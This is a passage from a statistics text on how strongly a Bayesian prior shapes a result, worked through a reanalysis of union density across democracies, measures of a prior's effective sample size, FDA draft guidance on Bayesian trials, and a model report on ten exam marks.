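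Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, reanalysed the data, which covered 20 countries that had been continuously democratic since the Second World War. These were all the available observations, so the countries are an apparent population in the sense of step one. However, Stephens had no concentration figures for nine of the countries and estimated the missing values from national income.

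The correlation between labour-force size and concentration was −0.92, so countries with small labour forces nearly always had concentrated economies. Stephens believed this made it impossible to put both variables in one equation. Western and Jackman point out that no statistical rule forbids it. They also regard leaving a variable out as a strong implicit prior, because it assumes the variable has no effect.

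Western and Jackman put both variables and a measure of left-wing government in a regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others fixed. They constructed a prior for each scholar, since neither had stated one.

- Wallerstein's prior for the effect of labour-force size has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Labour-force size is on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of −5 means that doubling the labour force lowers density by about 3.5 percentage points.
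- Stephens's prior for the effect of concentration has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. A coefficient of 10 means that density rises by 10 points if concentration rises by an amount equal to the American level.

Each scholar has a nearly flat prior for the other's variable, and both have the same prior for left-wing government. The table gives the estimates with 90 per cent intervals. For the last two rows, Western and Jackman multiplied the prior variances by ten to see how the estimates would change if both scholars were less certain.

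| Prior | Effect of labour-force size | Effect of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Flat for every variable | −6.5 (−12.7 to −0.2) | 0.4 (−31 to 32) |
| Wallerstein's | −5.4 (−8.9 to −2.0) | 4.9 (−16 to 25) |
| Stephens's | −4.8 (−7.7 to −1.9) | 9.4 (1.4 to 17.3) |
| Wallerstein's, variances × 10 | −6.2 (−11.8 to −0.6) | 1.6 (−27 to 31) |
| Stephens's, variances × 10 | −5.4 (−9.9 to −1.0) | 6.1 (−14 to 26) |

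Labour-force size has a negative effect in every row. Concentration has a clearly positive effect only under Stephens's own prior.

### Why a complete record can still be weak

If small countries nearly always have concentrated economies, Wallerstein's and Stephens's theories predict almost the same pattern of union density. The data then give a fairly good estimate of the combined effect of country size and economic concentration, but a poor estimate of how much each contributes. Countries that broke the pattern, such as a large one with a concentrated economy, would help to separate the two effects, but the researchers already had every country in the population.

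When two explanatory variables have correlation r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For size and concentration, r = −0.92, so the variance is about 6.5 times as large. If we ignore the third variable, the 20 countries therefore provide roughly as much information on either effect as three countries would if size and concentration were uncorrelated.

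The prior sample size from step three measures how much Stephens's prior influenced his result. With flat priors, the estimated effect of concentration has a standard deviation of 19.25, compared with 5 for his prior. Squaring the ratio shows that his prior carries 14.8 times as much information as the whole dataset, equivalent to about 300 countries, and has 94 per cent of the weight in the estimate. Wallerstein's prior for labour-force size is equivalent to about 46 countries and has 70 per cent of the weight. Even with its variance multiplied by ten, Stephens's prior is equivalent to 30 countries, more than there are in the population.

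Someone with Stephens's prior would give a probability of 97.7 per cent to concentration having a positive effect before seeing the data, and 97.4 per cent afterwards. The data slightly weakened the belief in a positive effect, so the interval from 1.4 to 17.3 comes from the prior, even though it looks like a finding.

The correlation also lets a prior for one variable affect the estimate for the other. Stephens's prior for labour-force size is flat, but his estimate changes from −6.5 to −4.8, and its standard deviation falls from 3.8 to 1.8. Since the data mostly determine the combined effect, attributing more of it to concentration leaves less for size.

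### Does the conclusion survive?

Western and Jackman concluded that the evidence for an effect of labour-force size is consistent with many priors, but that finding an effect of concentration depends decisively on believing in it beforehand. They also concluded that the data alone can't show which scholar is right.

Western and Jackman are right to be cautious about concentration. If we increase the standard deviation of Stephens's prior from 5 to 6, his 90 per cent interval includes zero, and nothing he wrote justifies choosing 5 over 6. They say they would readily have accepted 2.7 in place of 2.5 for Wallerstein.

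The conclusion about labour-force size is stronger, but it also has a tipping point. Western and Jackman based Stephens's prior on Britain, where concentration fell by about 0.3 during the 1980s and union density fell by about 15 points. They attributed a fifth of the fall in density, or 3 points, to concentration, which gives a prior mean of 3/0.3 = 10. If they had attributed a little over two fifths, the prior mean would have been about 21, and the interval for labour-force size would have included zero. They describe the method behind these priors as only illustrative.

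They also checked how much the results depended on each country, and Italy stood out. Without it, the flat-prior estimate for labour-force size shrinks from −6.5 to −2.1. The effect of size stays clearly negative under the two original priors, but under the wider versions every interval for size and concentration includes zero. Dropping Italy shows that a claim about industrial democracies in general depends heavily on one country, but it doesn't correct the results, because Italy is a real member of the population.

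The conclusion that the data can't settle the dispute therefore still holds, but the claim about labour-force size needs a warning about Italy. Some people object that priors let prejudice into the analysis. Western and Jackman reply that prejudice gets in anyway, through coding decisions and unreported searches for sensible-looking results. This seems true, and it is a reason to publish the priors, but it doesn't justify trusting them.

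### When there is no formula for the prior's weight

Stephens's prior weight was easy to calculate because the model was normal. For other models, statisticians have to measure a prior's influence indirectly. The table shows three such measures for the ten marks, using the priors of Flora, Simon and Ruth, which are centred on typical marks of 40, 60 and 0 respectively.

| Measure | Flora | Simon | Ruth |
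|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size before the data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Worth of the prior in marks, allowing for conflict | −1.7 | 1.4 | −9.1 |
| Change in the estimate of μ if the prior counts double | −1.9 | +1.3 | −8.3 |

#### Effective sample size

Satoshi Morita, Peter Thall and Peter Müller published a widely used version of effective sample size in 2008. Their method starts from a very vague prior and finds how many observations would bring it close to the actual prior. It measures closeness by curvature, which is how sharply the logarithm of a density bends. For a normal distribution, the curvature is one divided by the variance. Flora's prior has a curvature of 1/25 and each mark adds 1/100, so her prior is worth four marks, as in step three.

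Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, accept that this measure is useful for choosing a prior before any data arrive, but they share the objection from step three that it ignores the data.

Another version of the measure subtracts the number of real observations from the posterior's effective sample size. Viele recommends it for priors whose influence depends on the data, and warns that the result can be negative. Flora's mixture prior from step three, which combined her own prior with a vague alternative, is one such prior. After the ten marks, its posterior variance is 10.7. A flat prior would need 100/10.7, or 9.3, marks to give the same variance, so the mixture has contributed −0.7 marks. If the marks had averaged 40, it would have contributed 3.7. A report that gives only one of these numbers would mislead the board about this prior.

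#### Allowing for conflict

Reimherr and colleagues count a prior as harmful if it pulls the estimate away from the truth. They measure a posterior's uncertainty by its variance plus the squared distance between its mean and the true μ. They then ask how many observations someone with a flat prior would need to do equally well on average. Subtracting the actual number of observations gives the prior's worth, M. In the normal-normal model, their approximate formula simplifies to

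M = 2(κ₀ + n)²/(κ₀ + 2n + κ₀Δ²) − n

where Δ is the distance from the prior's centre to μ, in prior standard deviations. Nobody knows μ, so they replace it with the estimate from all the data under the flat prior, which is 52 for the exam. Δ is then 1.6 for Simon, 2.4 for Flora and 10.4 for Ruth. By this measure, Ruth's prior cancels out nine of her ten marks.

A prior centred exactly on 52 would be worth 6.3 marks instead of four. Reimherr and colleagues call such a prior "super-informative", because four real marks would rarely average exactly μ.

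This measure is weak for a short list because 52 may be some way from μ, with a standard error of 3.2 marks. If μ were 49, Flora's prior would be worth 0.6 marks and Simon's −1.0. If μ were 55, Flora's would be worth −3.5 and Simon's 4.0. We can't tell from the ten marks whether Flora's or Simon's prior is helping, although there is little doubt about Ruth's.

The method works better with more data. Reimherr and colleagues calculate M for subsets of increasing size and check whether it stays steady, as it should when the prior and the data agree. They advise limiting subset size to roughly the square root of the number of observations, which would be about three marks here. In data on 55 lupus patients, they found that a standard weakly informative prior was equivalent to about two to six patients, with little sign of conflict between the prior and the data.

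#### Power-scaling

Power-scaling raises the prior density to a power α and rescales it so that its total probability is 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior, and a power below 1 weakens it. Power-scaling a normal prior divides its variance by α, so the prior sample size changes from κ₀ to ακ₀. Western and Jackman's wider priors are their original ones raised to the power 1/10.

When the weight on the prior goes from half to double, Flora's estimate falls from 50.0 to 46.7, Simon's rises from 53.3 to 55.6, and Ruth's falls from 43.3 to 28.9. A model fitted by simulation doesn't have to be refitted for each power α, because the program can give every simulated value a new weight, equal to its prior density raised to the power α − 1, and recalculate the estimate. This makes the check practical for models with hundreds of parameters, which would take too long to refit under many priors.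 The recalculated estimate is less reliable if a few simulated values have most of the weight.

One can apply the same scaling to the likelihood. If changing the prior moves the posterior but changing the likelihood hardly does, the data probably contain little information about the target. If both changes move it a lot, the prior and the data may conflict, as they do for Ruth.

Power-scaling varies a prior's strength but not its centre. Flora's estimates under power-scaling range from 46.7 to 50.0, which doesn't show that an equally informed person would say 54.3. The check also fails completely for a uniform prior, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. If Flora's prior were uniform between 30 and 50, scaling it would change nothing, so the prior would seem to have no influence even though it rules out every value of μ above 50. For a small population, it is better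 to use power-scaling to find which priors matter and then refit the model with different centres and limits.

### What the American medicines regulator asks for

Companies seeking drug approval have an interest in using an optimistic prior. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), lists what a company should report about the prior's influence.

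Before the trial, the company should give the estimate that the prior alone implies and the prior's effective sample size. The FDA wants the effective sample size across the plausible range of outcomes, with its maximum and mean. It suggests comparing the effective sample size with the planned number of patients, or with the sum of the two. In the normal-normal model, the ratio to the sum is the prior's weight. If the prior's influence depends on the data, the company should recalculate that influence after the trial.

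The final report should include results under other reasonable priors and assess whether the prior conflicts with the data. For conjugate priors, the software described in *bayprior* (2026) calculates several measures of conflict by formula, including the tail probability from step three.

The FDA advises against one proposed measure of a prior's influence, the increase in the type I error rate. The type I error rate is the probability that a trial of a useless drug succeeds, and borrowing favourable results from earlier trials usually raises it. The FDA considers it inconsistent to judge a prior that assumes some effect by what would happen if there were none. This is a reasonable objection to using the error rate to measure influence, but a sceptical reader would still want to know how the prior performs if it is wrong, and the FDA does ask for simulations of that case.

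The published comments are mostly favourable, but they disagree about how much to require. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek propose two rules: the prior must be stated clearly, and readers must be able to assess its influence on the result. They add that a valid model of the data is just as critical. For the exam, that model includes the normal distribution and the value of σ. Flora and Simon make the same assumptions about both, so they could both be wrong.

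The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) asked the FDA to clarify how companies should estimate effective sample size, particularly for mixture priors. Flora's mixture shows why, since its effective sample size was 3.7 marks or −0.7, depending on the data. Viele calls most definitions of effective sample size heuristic and says people shouldn't treat the number as an absolute measure.

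Industry groups worry about the workload. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that the drug makers' association PhRMA wants separate expectations for noninformative priors, because they contain less to justify and check. That is fair when there are plenty of data, but with few data a prior that looks neutral can determine the answer, as the uniform prior for σ did with two marks.

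Viele gives another example, in which a prior for a response rate is so vague that it counts as almost no patients and puts nearly all its probability close to 0 or 1. If the first five patients all respond, the posterior probability that the true rate is above 99.9 per cent is 99.95 per cent. The amount of checking should therefore depend on how much data there will be, whatever the prior is called.

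### A model report on the ten marks

A report to the board could read as follows.

Ten people sat this exam, and the board has all ten marks. The marks average 52, and six of them are 50 or more. These figures are exact and do not depend on any prior.

The board also wants to know μ, what the average mark would have been if many more candidates of the same kind had sat the same paper. The analysis treats the candidates as exchangeable and their marks as draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Two examiners read the questions before seeing any marks. Flora thought they were hard and Simon thought they were easy.

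| Prior for μ | Worth in marks, beside N = 10 | Estimate of μ | 95% interval | Probability that μ is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, for reference | 0 | 52.0 | 45.8 to 58.2 | 26% |
| Flora, N(40, 5²) | 4 | 48.6 | 43.3 to 53.8 | 70% |
| Simon, N(60, 5²) | 4 | 54.3 | 49.0 to 59.5 | 5% |

The prior has 29 per cent of the weight in both Flora's and Simon's estimates. The probability of a mean at least as far from the prior's centre as 52 was 4 per cent under Flora's prior and 18 per cent under Simon's. The marks are therefore a little surprising under Flora's prior, but not surprising enough to discard it.

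The standard deviation of 10 is uncertain. Under a standard vague prior, the top of its 95 per cent interval is 18.2. At that value, each examiner's prior would carry as much weight as 13 observed marks, and their estimates would be 45.2 and 56.6.

The candidates' certificates depend only on their marks. All three analyses give a probability of more than 99 per cent that μ is above 40, but only Flora's supports making the replacement paper easier. No further marks will come from this exam, so before deciding, the board should ask other examiners who have not seen the results to judge how hard the questions are.
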